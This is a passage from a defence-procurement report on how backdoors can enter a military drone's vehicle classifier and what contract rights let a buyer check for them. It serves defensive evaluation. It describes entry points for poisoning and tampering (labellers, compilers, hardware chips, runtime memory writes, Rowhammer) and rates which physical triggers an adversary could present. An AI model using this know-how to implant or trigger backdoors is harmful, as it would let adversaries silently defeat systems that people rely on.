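Employees of a labelling firm usually cannot alter the images, but they can implant a backdoor through false labels alone if some of the images already contain the trigger. Souly and colleagues note that developers often gather fine-tuning data through outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate. They add that researchers have studied the practicality of this route less than that of poisoning through the web.

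The firm's records determine whether anyone could trace such an attack. If two people label each image independently and the firm stores both answers, a dishonest labeller will disagree with colleagues unusually often on one kind of vehicle. That pattern is not visible if the firm delivers only the final labels, so deliberate errors look like careless ones.

The prime contractor's engineers choose the data, write the training code and save the weights, so they could poison the examples or change how the code uses them. The dataset the contractor archives may also differ from the one used in training. To check for a difference, an investigator would need the code, its change history and the training logs.

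The publisher of a base model can change any part of it, and an outsider can pose as the publisher. Reese and colleagues describe the PoisonGPT demonstration, in which researchers tried to lead users to a tampered model using a name that closely resembled a legitimate one. Hosting services are another risk. Reese and colleagues cite the security firm Wiz, which found and reported weaknesses in Hugging Face, a large public model repository, and in an AI service run by the software company SAP. The weaknesses gave Wiz's researchers access to other customers' private models or data, and an intruder with similar access might have been able to alter a model.

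Anyone who can overwrite a model file can change its weights directly. This leaves no poisoned image for a data review to find, and the training records remain accurate because they describe an honest run that somebody altered afterwards. The altered file will differ from any earlier copy, so a hash recorded at the end of training would expose the change. A hash recorded after the alteration would only confirm that the altered file had stayed the same. (A later section covers signatures and records of origin.)

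### Backdoors in the architecture

A network's architecture is the arrangement of operations it applies to an input. Developers normally keep it separate from the weights, at least in principle, and can retrain the weights without changing it. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) surveys attacks that add operations to the architecture. The added operations do nothing on ordinary inputs and override the network's output when the trigger appears.

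An architecture backdoor can survive even complete retraining. In one experiment that Childress and colleagues cite, researchers reset every weight in a network and trained it again on clean images. The architecture backdoor still had an attack success rate of 96.2%, while the rate for a conventional BadNets backdoor fell below 2%. If the government retrained the vehicle classifier on its own data but reused the contractor's network definition, it could reproduce the backdoor.

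An architecture backdoor leaves a trace that a person can read, unlike one spread across millions of weights. A reviewer can list the operations and ask what each is for, but an inserted operation is easy to miss. In a study that Childress and colleagues describe, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed a branch that the researchers had inserted. If the contractor claims to use a standard published design, an automatic comparison with that design should work much better than reading. A contractor's own design has no published version to compare it with, so the government would need an explanation of every part.

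### Converting the model for field hardware

A drone rarely runs the same version of the classifier that the contractor trained. To run it on the drone's small processor, engineers export the network to a standard file format, and a compiler turns that file into instructions for that chip. The engineers may also compress the network by storing each weight with fewer digits, for example by rounding 0.7312 to 0.75. The software for these steps often comes from other companies, and every step produces a new file.

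A tampered compiler or export tool can add a backdoor to a clean model. Childress and colleagues describe ImpNet, a research demonstration in which the compiler inserted the backdoor. A reviewer who examined the original network would have found nothing wrong, and the compiled model was as accurate as the original on ordinary inputs. Their survey also describes cases in which tampered export tools added dormant branches to clean networks while saving them.

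Compression rounds a model's weights. Even without tampering, this shifts almost every weight slightly and can change the answer on images where two classes have nearly equal scores. An attacker could also, in principle, prepare weights that work normally until they are rounded.

A test of the original model therefore evaluates a version that nobody will use in the field. If government testers ran the 3,000 images on the contractor's workstation, the 3% error rate they measured applies to the workstation version. They would need to repeat the test on the converted model, using the same type of processor as the drone's.

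An attacker can split a backdoor between a model and the processor that runs it. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) describes one such attack, HAMLOCK, built by researchers at the universities of Tennessee and Florida. With the altered model on the altered chip, the simplest version misclassified every triggered image. Away from that chip, the same model misclassified fewer than 1% of them, and two tools designed to detect tampered models did not flag it. The attacker must tamper with both the model and the chip, so the attacker would probably be a well-resourced state. But according to Help Net Security, many of these specialised chips come from outside design houses and foundries, so there are opportunities to tamper with them.

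Running the test on field hardware brings the product the government examines closer to the one it will use, but it does not make the trigger any more likely to appear among the 3,000 images. The testers can also run the original and converted models on the same images and investigate every disagreement. This should catch conversion errors and clumsy tampering, though a dormant backdoor would cause no disagreement on ordinary images.

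A stronger check is for the government to do its own conversion of the original model, using tools from a source it trusts, and compare the result with the contractor's file. The two files may differ without any tampering if the tool versions or settings differ, so the contractor would have to supply those details along with the original and converted models.

### Storage, updates and the running machine

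After acceptance, someone with administrative access to the file store that holds the model can replace it. Recording a hash of the accepted file lets the government detect this, but only if the field computer checks the file against that hash every time it loads the model.

An update is harder to handle because the file is supposed to change. If the contractor retrains the classifier on new footage, the new weights could contain a backdoor that the old ones did not, and the original test did not cover them. However well the earlier model did, 100 correct answers out of 100 on the updated model support only a claim that its error rate is below about 3%. The first version's good results therefore don't justify testing the update lightly, though programmes may be tempted to do so.

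When a computer starts the model, it copies the weights from storage into memory. An intruder who can write to that memory can change the model while it runs. Eclypsium, a hardware security firm, demonstrated this, according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News in October 2026. Its researchers remotely altered the weights of a model running on an Nvidia computing platform, greatly increasing the model's estimated probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, a model on a tampered machine generated advice telling a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the researchers said the user would see no sign of it.

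To carry out the attack, an intruder generally needs access to a network that reaches either a server's data processing unit, which handles networking and security tasks, or its baseboard management controller, a small computer that administrators use to manage the server remotely. Certain security settings must also be off. An Nvidia spokesperson told CNN that the company "did not identify anything the industry wasn't previously aware of" and that strong memory protections can block the attack. Eclypsium replied that the protections depend on how their owners configure and use them. Two independent experts who reviewed the work for CNN found it credible, and one, Joe FitzPatrick, said the attack was fundamentally the same as others that write directly to memory.

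The method of access is old, but its use to change a model's answers on a chosen subject is a useful warning to people who regard a model as safe once they have checked the file. Other work suggests that intruders could reach the components involved. In *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, Stas Lyakhov of Eclypsium had already demonstrated an attack on a host computer from an Nvidia data processing unit. Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's own security team found 18 vulnerabilities in the software of these controllers and developed nine working exploits.

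The CNN report does not describe a trigger, so the demonstration was closer to a targeted change of answers than to a backdoor as defined here. It may be even harder to investigate, because the file on disk never changes and a hash check would pass. Restarting the model would normally reload the original weights, which would repair the model and destroy the evidence.

Intruders can also corrupt memory without direct write access. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain memory cells so intensively that neighbouring cells change their contents. The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* describes an attack on an Nvidia graphics card in which one flipped bit changed the exponent of a model's weight, the part of the number that sets its scale. Nvidia recommended turning on error correction. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*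 reports that researchers from the same university disclosed a stronger version in August 2026, which worked on four Nvidia workstation cards despite error correction. On one card, the attack also forced a reset about every two hours, which an operator might notice. Flipped bits seem better suited to wrecking a model's accuracy than to implanting a precise trigger, but the newer attack could also give the intruder full control of the host computer.

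All these demonstrations used data-centre or workstation equipment, so they apply to a headquarters server that analyses drone video, but less clearly to the processor on the drone.

### What the lack of known attacks is worth

Researchers have reached many of these entry points in practice. Confirmed malicious attacks are fewer, and most of the known ones had aims other than implanting a trigger. Childress and colleagues list two cases: in 2022 attackers compromised a software component used by early builds of PyTorch, a popular tool for training networks, and in 2024 models containing malware were discovered on Hugging Face. Reese and colleagues cite a press report that an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance sabotaged model training by changing code, though they caution that the information is limited. They also mention attempts to mislead Gmail's spam filter by gradually changing what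 it learned to treat as unwanted. ExecutiveGov cites a study of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that tried to get AI models to repeat its propaganda. Follow-up research found popular chatbots citing the network's sites, but the chatbots may have found those pages through live web searches, so the citations do not prove that the network changed any model's weights.

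None of these cases involved a confirmed hidden trigger. The closest finding came from Guardian, a commercial scanner that had examined 4.47 million versions of models on Hugging Face. It raised about 352,000 warnings across 51,700 models, some of them for structures that resembled architecture backdoors. The total covers every kind of unsafe or suspicious finding, so it doesn't measure how common backdoors are. Childress and colleagues note that no public analysis has shown that anyone could trigger the flagged branches, and they classify them as suspicious only. Sims reports in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that no Rowhammer attacks on graphics cards have been reported outside research.

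How reassuring this clean record is depends on how likely investigators were to discover an attack. Suppose they had a 50% chance of discovering each backdoor, independently of the others. If there had been four attacks, the chance of discovering none would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%, so a clean record would be good evidence that there had been no more than a handful. If the chance of discovering each were only 10%, investigators would still have about a 5% chance of discovering none of 28 attacks. Nobody knows the true probability, but it is probably low, because a backdoor causes no failures for investigators to examine until the attacker uses it.

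Malware in model files is much easier to discover than backdoors, because security companies have decades of experience in recognising it. This is partly why investigators have found malware but no backdoors.

Reese and colleagues' conclusion is also limited by their sample, which came from public repositories. A state that wanted to defeat one army's vehicle classifier would do better to approach the labelling firm or an engineer at the contractor than to put its backdoor in a model that thousands of strangers download and examine. The backdoored model might then never appear in public.

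If backdoors were a cheap and reliable way to make money, criminals would probably have used them often enough for somebody to notice. Stolen passwords and malicious code give an attacker immediate control, whereas a backdoor works only if the buyer deploys the model and the attacker can later present the trigger. The scarcity of known criminal cases is a good argument that most commercial models contain no deliberate backdoor. The argument is much weaker for a military model, because an adversary state may be willing to wait years for a single use and does not need to make a profit.

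## Which triggers an adversary could use in the field

An adversary that has implanted a backdoor still has to put the trigger in front of the sensor, perhaps years later and in bad weather. Many triggers that work in an edited image file would fail in the field. An evaluator cannot test every possible trigger, but can work out which ones an adversary could use against a particular system and look hardest for those.

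### What a trigger has to survive

A field trigger must be rare and under the adversary's control, the two conditions given in IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024). It must also work despite the effects of the sensor, the weather and the video link.

For a drone, the main difficulty is making the trigger large enough for the camera to see. Suppose each pixel covers 10 centimetres of ground. The Post-it-sized stickers used in the BadNets experiment would fill less than one pixel, while a one-metre square would fill about 100. From twice the distance with the same lens, the square would fill about 25. Viewing angle also matters. A panel lying flat on a roof looks half as long from 30 degrees above the horizon as from directly overhead, and a mark on a vehicle's side can't be seen from overhead. Compressing the video for a radio link discards fine detail, so a faint pattern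 may never reach the classifier.

*Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) criticises earlier attacks for ignoring distance, lighting and rain, which make it hard to fool a detector outdoors. According to *BadDet+* (2026), Doan and colleagues found in 2024 that synthetic triggers transferred poorly to physical objects such as traffic signs. A success rate measured on edited images therefore poorly predicts how well the same trigger would work outdoors.

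Some triggers work only under extra conditions. Reese and colleagues built some that affected only one class of object, some that had to be in a certain part of the image, and some that had to be a certain colour. A tester who tries the right mark in the wrong place will see nothing unusual. The conditions also make the attack less reliable, since dust or evening light could change the colour of a red mark enough that it no longer works as a trigger.

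### Objects in front of a camera

Some of the strongest results with real objects come from *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022), which tested object detectors, models that find the objects in an image and draw a box around each one. The backdoor made them fail to detect a person wearing a particular T-shirt. The tests covered three popular detectors on up to 19 videos, which gave 11,800 frames. In most scenes the attack success rate was about 100%, and the attack still worked at long distances, at extreme camera angles and when the cloth was folded. Frames from one video resemble each other, so the evidence is closer to 19 trials than to 11,800. The distances were probably still much shorter than those between a drone and a truck.

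*Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks* found that two-stage detectors, which first pick out promising regions and then classify them, resisted the attacks better than other types when the attacker could only poison the data. An attacker who controlled the training could overcome that resistance. In tests where a developer adapted a backdoored model to a new task, the attacks' average success rate was still 78%.

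Some objects make poor triggers. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tested sunglasses, bandanas, white tape, tattoos and earrings on face-recognition models, and the earrings failed. An adversary who cannot test the delivered model might not learn that it had also chosen a poor trigger.

The trigger can also be a combination of ordinary things. According to *CIS-BA* (2025), earlier researchers attacked object detectors by exploiting combinations of objects and labels in images with several objects. Test footage may contain plenty of tractors and buses but hardly any images with both. If two features each appear in one image in 100, independently of each other, they appear together in only one in 10,000. A tester who checks each feature separately would miss the combination.

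### Sixteen triggers in one model

Success rates from different studies are hard to compare because the models and data differ. Reese and colleagues reproduce results from a 2024 competition that largely avoided this problem by using a single network, a ResNet-50 trained to classify everyday photographs, with 16 backdoors in it.

| Type of trigger | Number | Examples | Attack success rate | Average |
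|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 4 | Smiley face, green star | 92.0–98.0% | 94.8% |
| Style | 4 | Elephant skin, wood grain | 82.0–100% | 94.0% |
| Natural object | 8 | Fork, apple, chair | 17.6–42.8% | 32.9% |

The natural objects probably did worse because they vary so much. Forks in photographs differ in shape, size and angle, while a patch is almost the same every time. This would also explain why the T-shirt worked so well, since the network had to learn only one particular shirt. For an evaluator, a specific item that an adversary could issue to its troops is a greater concern than a category such as "anyone carrying a shovel".

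Style triggers change the texture of the whole image, for example to look like elephant skin. Reese and colleagues also built image-wide colour filters, such as a sepia tint. These triggers can be very reliable, but an adversary on the ground cannot change the texture of an entire scene. It would need access to the camera, its software or the video feed, and someone with that access could do damage in simpler ways. Low sun or haze might also imitate a colour filter and set off the backdoor when the adversary did not intend it.

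### When a weak trigger is enough

Reese and colleagues point out that a low success rate may still serve an attacker if the model meets the trigger many times or has many users. A weak backdoor may also need fewer poisoned examples and attract less attention. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *a*)^*k*.

A trigger that works 33% of the time, the average for natural objects, has an 86% chance of working at least once in five tries and a 98% chance in ten. The weakest trigger in the competition, a chair that worked 17.6% of the time, has an 86% chance of working at least once in ten tries. Repeated tries suit an intruder who needs only one malicious connection to get past a network monitor and loses little when the others fail.

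The trigger does not suit a column of ten tanks that must all go unnoticed. If it works on each tank independently with probability *a* = 0.33, the chance that it works on all ten is about one in 65,000. With *a* at 0.95, the chance is still only 60%.

The rule for raising an alert matters for the same reason. Suppose the drone films a tank in 30 frames and the software alerts an operator if it recognises the tank in any of them. A trigger with an *a* of 0.95 would have to work in all 30 frames to prevent an alert, which would happen 21% of the time if the frames were independent. Real frames are not independent, so the true figure is between 21% and 95%. If the software judges the tank on a single frame, the trigger works 95% of the time.

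Weak triggers are also harder to find by random sampling. When one image in 1,000 carries the trigger, a 3,000-image test has a 94% chance of including a triggered failure if *a* is 0.95, but only a 63% chance if *a* is 0.33. (A later section covers whether scanning tools find weak triggers.)

### Aerial, thermal and radar images

In *OOBA*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) say that the security of object detection in overhead images has had too little attention, particularly against backdoors. Their attack targets the position that a detector reports for an object. A test that counts only correct class labels could miss it, because the model might still label a tank correctly while reporting the wrong position.

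Reese and colleagues also built triggers that moved, added or deleted bounding boxes. Some of the triggers were in the background and affected every object of a class in the image, so an adversary might not have to mark each vehicle. In one aerial-style example, the trigger was on a roundabout, where it could be mistaken for public art.

Researchers have also used printed patches outdoors, on and beside real cars, to attack an aerial vehicle detector. The work shows that such tests are practical, but it gives no success rate for a trigger because the patches were adversarial examples and the detector had no backdoor.

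The trigger has to suit the sensor. A painted mark at the same temperature as the metal around it may barely show in a thermal image. *Physical Backdoor* therefore studied temperature-based triggers for thermal infrared detectors, in edited images and in the physical world.

Paint has even less effect on synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image from radio echoes. *CMo-IABA* (Zeng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a backdoor on six types of SAR image classifier, using one public collection of ship images and another, MSTAR, of military ground vehicles. It reports a better combination of attack success and invisibility than five earlier attacks. But a tank crew has no way to produce the trigger, which was a pattern of altered pixels in the finished image.

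An adversary on the ground could change the radar image only by changing the echoes, for instance with corner reflectors, which are metal shapes that send radar waves back towards their source. *SAIPAS* (2025), which simulated such an attack using adversarial examples, reports that nobody had physically demonstrated an attack on SAR target recognition. Like that attack, a backdoor trigger made of reflectors would have to work even though echoes change with the radar's viewing direction. The MSTAR dataset is also easier than real surveillance, because every vehicle sits in the centre of its image. For now, radar triggers seem a greater risk from someone inside the data pipeline than from an army in the field.

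### Radio signals, network traffic, phrases and movement

An adversary has more control when it transmits the signal that the model takes as input. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) simulated an attack on models that identify how a radio signal encodes its information. In the simulation, the trigger was robust to noise. The attack success rate was about 95% when the signal was moderately stronger than the noise, and it stayed above 92% at signal-to-noise ratios from −8 decibels, where the noise is about six times as powerful as the signal, to 10 decibels, where the signal is ten times as powerful as the noise.

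An attacker has similar control over network traffic. Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, implanted a backdoor in an intrusion detector to test a defence. The detector classified summaries of network connections as benign or malicious, using about 1.9 million records from simulated attacks on a small business. The researchers, most of them at Norway's defence research establishment, chose the packets' "time to live" as the trigger, a counter that limits how many routers a packet can pass through. They chose it for realism, because an attacker can change it by changing the packets. The sender sets the starting value, but every router on the way subtracts one, so the value that reaches the detector also depends on the route.

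For a language model, the trigger can be a phrase in any document that the adversary expects the other side to process. Reese and colleagues found that a string of random words rarely occurs by accident but looks odd to a reader, while a common idiom blends in but may activate the backdoor unintentionally. Copying doesn't alter text, so a text trigger is more dependable than a painted one, but translation or a scanning error could destroy an exact phrase. An evaluator should therefore know whether the model receives original text or a translation.

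A trigger can be the way objects are positioned, rather than an object itself. In one of Reese and colleagues' simulations, a wheeled robot using lidar, which measures distance with light, learned to drive to a target and avoid an obstacle. Other objects normally moved around it at random. When they took up set positions relative to the robot, such as flanking or tailing it, the backdoor made it head for the obstacle. People or vehicles could imitate such a formation without carrying any unusual mark, so inspecting their appearance would not reveal the trigger.

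### Would an adversary bother?

There are good reasons to doubt that an army would rely on such triggers. Outsiders often cannot access military training data. The adversary has to choose its trigger before training ends, possibly years before a war, without knowing which supplier will win the contract or which camera the drone will carry. The contractor may retrain the model and weaken the backdoor, and the adversary usually cannot test the trigger on the finished product. If the plan depends on four such uncertainties, each with an independent 50% chance of going the adversary's way, it has about a 6% chance of working.

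Jamming and decoys need none of this preparation. A jammer that cuts the drone's video link works no matter who supplied the classifier, and a good dummy tank can also deceive human analysts. For an adversary that wants to hide one convoy next month, these are probably better options.

Closed data gives military models less protection than it first appears to. Høyheim and colleagues note that high-quality labelled data is scarce, so a military developer may have to use open data or adapt a model trained on another dataset. Some data on military subjects is also public. MSTAR, which two US defence research bodies developed, is publicly available and includes labelled radar images of tanks and armoured personnel carriers, according to *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026). Anyone can also buy commercial satellite images or download a public base model.

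That openness allows an adversary to partly test a trigger in advance by adapting the same base model to similar public images and checking whether the trigger still works. The 78% success rate after adaptation suggests that triggers can survive in at least some detectors, although the contractor's data and settings would differ.

An adversary can also keep a trigger in reserve with little effort. An adversary with a 6% chance of success in one model would have about a 46% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. The attempts would not be fully independent if every contractor retrained in the same way, and each attempt adds a risk of discovery. Operators usually notice jamming, whereas a triggered classifier appears to be working normally.

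The doubts seem strongest for a short-lived system that is built on closed data and is easy to deceive by other means. They are weaker for a model that will serve for years, uses a public base model and makes decisions that no human checks. A patient adversary has more ways to tamper with such a model and more to gain from a failure that nobody notices.

### Candidate triggers for the vehicle classifier

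The classifier in the drone purchase uses ordinary video and a public base model. An adversary would most likely want the classifier to label military vehicles as civilian, and the adversary fully controls how its own vehicles look. The table applies the criteria to some candidate triggers, assuming each pixel covers 10 centimetres.

| Candidate | Rare in test footage? | Can the adversary present it? | Can the camera see it? | Priority |
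|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small sticker | Yes | Yes | No, less than one pixel | Low |
| Metre-wide mark on the roof or upper hull | Yes, until first used | Yes | Yes, unless covered by mud or snow | High |
| Tarpaulin with an unusual pattern | Yes | Yes | Yes, though folds change it | High |
| Common equipment, such as fuel cans | Often not | Yes | Sometimes | Medium |
| Vehicles in an unusual formation | Possibly | Yes | Only if the model sees the whole scene | Depends on the design |
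| Tint across the whole image | Usually | Only with access to the video system | Yes | Low in the field |
| Radar reflector | Yes | Yes | Only as a visible object | Low |

The large mark would not look strange, because armies already paint recognition marks on their vehicles. A trigger that caused the opposite error, making the classifier report civilian vehicles as military, would be worse in some ways because it could provoke an attack on civilians. However, the adversary would have to put the mark on vehicles that it might not own.

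Testers can put several large marks and patterned covers on a few vehicles, film them from the drone's normal height and angles, and send the video through the same compression the drone uses in service. They should film the same vehicles without the marks for comparison. If none of 20 different marks changes how the classifier labels the vehicles, the testers can be fairly confident that those 20 are harmless on those vehicles in those conditions, but the adversary may use a mark they didn't test.

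## Buying the data rights needed to inspect and retrain

To look for triggers beyond the marks that testers try in the field, the government can search the training images, compare the delivered weights with earlier copies, or train a replacement on data it has checked. All three require material from the contractor and legal permission to use it, and a buyer can easily obtain one without the other. For example, the government may have a licence to use the training images but no contract term obliging the contractor to hand them over, or it may have the images but not be allowed to show them to the specialists it hires.

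A military buyer should negotiate the rights to inspect and retrain a model before it awards the contract, while competition gives each company a reason to keep its price for the data low. After the award, only one company has the data, and it has less reason to keep the price low. A later contract also can't recover records that have already been deleted. Engineers overwrite intermediate weights to save space, and a labelling firm may keep only its final labels.

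Defence contracts have often included a deferred-ordering clause, which lets the government order technical data or software generated under the contract for up to three years after acceptance. The clause is a useful fallback, but it probably doesn't cover the public base model or any images the vendor already owned.

### What to ask for

| Item | What the contract should specify | Check it makes possible |
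|---|---|---|
| Raw images | Original files, with the source, date and place of each | Searching for repeated marks; retraining |
| Labels and labeller records | Each labeller's separate answers, under a code number | Tracing false labels to a person or batch |
| Training code, settings and logs | Software versions, data order and random seeds | Repeating the training run |
| Network definition | Every operation, and any published design it follows | Looking for added operations |
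| Weights at several stages | The base model as downloaded, the adapted model and the field version | Finding the stage at which a fault appeared |
| Base-model identity | Publisher, exact version, download date and hash | Comparing the file with the publisher's; checking its legal status |
| Contractor's test sets | Images, labels and the supplier of each | Looking for false labels and overlap with the training data |

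(The next section covers how much such records prove.)

Intermediate weights are easy to overlook, but testers need them to trace where a fault entered the model. Suppose a patterned tarpaulin makes the vehicle classifier label tanks as civilian trucks. Testers can run the same images through the adapted model from before its conversion for the drone. If that version labels them correctly, the fault entered during conversion. If it also fails, testers can adapt a fresh copy of the base model using clean images and repeat the test. If the new version still fails, the fault probably lies in the base model. Otherwise, it probably came from the contractor's data, code or staff.

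The expensive part of getting this material is permission, and storage is a poor reason for not delivering any of it. A set of 200,000 images at 5 megabytes each takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. An image network with 25 million weights, at four bytes per weight, takes up about 100 megabytes, so ten saved copies from different stages of training need about one gigabyte.

The contractor cannot sell the base model's training data, which it probably never had. The contract can require the contractor to identify the base model and disclose that it does not have the training data. The government can then decide whether to accept that model or pay for one with better records.

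### Who paid for development

The Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS) sets out the standard data rights, which depend mainly on who paid to develop an item and whether it is a commercial product.

| Category | Usual basis | What the government may do | Can it hire another firm to retrain the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rights | The government paid for all the development | Use, change and disclose the item for any purpose | Yes |
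| Government-purpose rights | The government and the contractor both paid | Use it freely inside government, and let outsiders use it for government work but not commercially | Yes |
| Limited rights | The contractor paid for technical data | Use and change it inside government, but not for manufacture | Generally not without permission |
| Restricted rights | The contractor paid for noncommercial software | Run it on one computer at a time, keep backups and modify it | Only under narrow exceptions |
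| Commercial licence | The supplier sells or offers the product to the public | Whatever the licence allows | Only if the licence allows it |

Government-purpose rights normally become unlimited after five years. The parties can also negotiate a special licence that differs from the standard categories, and this is often the most useful choice for a trained model.

The last column of the table matters because the government may not have the staff to scan or retrain a model itself. Limited and restricted rights allow some disclosure to the support contractors who advise the government on a programme. That might cover a firm hired to scan the classifier, but is a weak basis for hiring a competitor to rebuild it.

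Officials apply the funding test to the smallest part they can practicably separate, so one delivery can fall into several categories. In the vehicle purchase, the base model comes under its publisher's public licence. Images from the data vendor's existing catalogue probably come under a commercial licence, while labels that the vendor produced at government expense might carry unlimited rights. Training code that the contractor had already written with its own money would carry restricted rights. The adapted weights result from all of these, and nobody can separate the part that the government paid for.

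The FAR overhaul does not appear to have changed this basic scheme, though clause numbers and details may have changed. The funding test for technical data is in title 10 of the US Code, which agencies cannot rewrite through a deviation. The rules for software depend more on the regulation, so they are easier to change. In October, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) still described federal funding as the basis of the government's rights under existing law.

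### Whether weights are software

To use these categories, an official must know whether an item is software or technical data, and weights don't clearly belong to either. The DFARS has long defined computer software as programs, source code and related material that would allow someone to reproduce the software, excluding databases. A program is a set of instructions that can make a computer perform an operation, and technical data is recorded scientific or technical information other than software.

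The best argument for treating weights as software is that nobody can reproduce the classifier without them, since the code alone describes an untrained network that gives useless answers. But weights contain no instructions. A separate program reads them and does the arithmetic, much as a navigation program reads a map file. In that respect they resemble a database, and so may be technical data. A contractor could also argue that they are neither, because the drafters had manuals and source code in mind rather than numbers that no engineer wrote.

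Congress mentioned model weights in one recent law but did not settle the question. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 lists "numerical parameters (including model weights)" separately from source code and from the data used in development. The text is reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). The list defines what the Pentagon must protect from theft and tampering, applies only to that section, and grants no rights to use anything.

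If the contractor paid for all the development, the government's rights could depend on whether the weights count as software, technical data or neither. If they are software, restricted rights let the government modify the classifier but run it on only one computer at a time, which is useless for a fleet of 40 drones. If they are technical data, limited rights allow copying within the government, but the contractor might argue that loading the weights onto new drones counts as manufacture, which limited rights do not permit. If they are neither, the standard clauses may give the government no rights in them.

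A buyer can avoid the argument by naming the weights as a separate deliverable and listing their permitted uses, whatever legal category the weights fall into. The list should include testing and reverse engineering. Commercial software licences often forbid reverse engineering, and a supplier could claim that the ban covers trigger inversion, in which an inspector works backwards from a model's outputs to find a pattern that acts as a trigger.

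### Delivery, options, escrow and supervised access

The government does not have to take possession of everything on the first day.

| Arrangement | Cost | Checks it allows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full delivery | Highest at the start | All of them, before and after acceptance | The government must store and protect the material |
| Priced option | A small fee, then a fixed price if used | All of them, but only after the government pays | Records may vanish unless the contractor must keep them |
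| Escrow | A fee to the holder, and usually something to the supplier | None until release, then nearly all | The deposit may be incomplete or wrong |
| Supervised access | Low for the supplier, but uses staff time | Reading records, checking labels and running agreed tools | The supplier controls the setting, and independent retraining is usually impossible |

With a priced option, the contractor promises to deliver the material later at a price fixed now. Suppose, using invented figures, that full delivery costs $400,000, while an option costs $40,000 to hold and another $500,000 to use. The option's average cost is $40,000 plus $500,000 times the chance of using it, which is less than the cost of full delivery if that chance is below 72%. A programme that intends to examine the training data before acceptance is certain to use the option, so it should buy full delivery. An option suits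 material that the programme would need only after an incident, and it should last as long as the model stays in service.

In escrow, an independent company holds a copy of the materials needed to rebuild the model and releases it when a stated event occurs, such as the contractor's bankruptcy. "The government suspects a backdoor" is a poor release condition because the contractor can dispute whether the suspicion is reasonable. A written request from a named official after a reproducible failure would be easier to apply. Somebody should rebuild the model from the deposit before the government accepts the deposit. Two training runs often produce slightly different weights even without tampering, so the rebuilt model should match the original's accuracy but doesn't need identical weights.

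Supervised access is much weaker against a dishonest supplier, who can prepare a clean dataset for the visit. Visitors can reduce this risk by recording hashes of the files early in development and checking them later, though matching hashes don't prove that the supplier trained on those files.

Congress has pushed the Pentagon towards several of these arrangements for repair data. Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, summarises section 805 of the 2026 act, which requires the department to list the data and rights it holds for major systems. When data is missing, the department must take this up with the contractor if the contract required the data, or ask the contractor for options if it didn't. It must also consider escrow, and for commercial products it must seek a customised licence when it needs more access than ordinary customers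 get.

Section 805 covers technical data and software needed for maintenance and repair, on large acquisition programmes and on faster ones above certain dollar thresholds. Its definition doesn't mention training data, though a programme office might argue that retraining a classifier is maintenance. A modest software purchase may also fall below the thresholds. The section is more useful here as a model for a contract than as a source of rights.

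### Suppliers' objections

Suppliers' most serious worry is about trade secrets. A labelled dataset may cost millions of dollars, and the training code may contain the methods that make a company competitive. In its letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that companies should not have to surrender the intellectual property rights that "enable continued investment and innovation". It prefers to settle disputes through mediation and an ombudsman. The worry about trade secrets is reasonable, especially for a small firm that depends on one product.

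The other side of this dispute has mostly been about repairs. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll and other senior Pentagon leaders say that contract restrictions sometimes prevent the military from repairing its own equipment, according to Breaking Defense's *HASC adopts FY27 defense policy bill, adds right to repair language* (2026). Repair can mean giving a company's designs to a rival that will make the parts, but inspecting a model for backdoors requires much less disclosure. The government can agree to keep the material on its own machines, bind outside specialists to secrecy and promise not to use the material for a competing product. A supplier may have innocent reasons for refusing even these terms, so refusal is not evidence of sabotage, but it leaves the government less reason to trust the model.

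Third-party licences are harder to deal with because the data vendor may have licensed its images to the prime contractor alone, and the contractor cannot pass on rights it doesn't have. If the government discovers this only at delivery, it may have to negotiate with a vendor that knows the government has no alternative. Before award, the contractor can choose another vendor or buy a broader licence. If neither is possible, the vendor could let the government access the images directly without keeping a copy.

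Price is a good reason not to buy every right for every model. A tool that sorts maintenance photographs probably doesn't justify $400,000 of training records. The Chamber points out that the Pentagon can already negotiate for additional rights, including in privately funded data, so a programme office can buy only the rights its checks require. This works well during a competition but poorly if the government first asks after award. Full delivery also creates another copy that an adversary could steal and that the government must pay to protect.

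### The 2026 act

The defence authorisation act is the annual law that sets US military policy. The act for fiscal year 2026, signed on 18 December 2025, has four sections relevant to compromised models.

| Section | Main requirement | Dates in the law |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | A department-wide policy on AI security, and a report on current practice | Policy by 16 June 2026; report by 31 August 2026 |
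| 1513 | A security framework for AI the department acquires, followed by rules for contractors | Status update by 16 June 2026; no deadline for the framework or rules |
| 1532 | Removal of certain Chinese AI, and a ban on its use by contractors | 17 January 2026 |
| 1533 | A team to write an assessment framework, then assessments of major AI systems | Team by 1 June 2026; framework by 1 June 2027; assessments by 1 January 2028 |

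Section 1512, set out in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), requires the policy to address model tampering, supply-chain attacks and attacks through the files that store models, and to include standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. Data poisoning appears by name in section 1513, although the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists it under section 1512.

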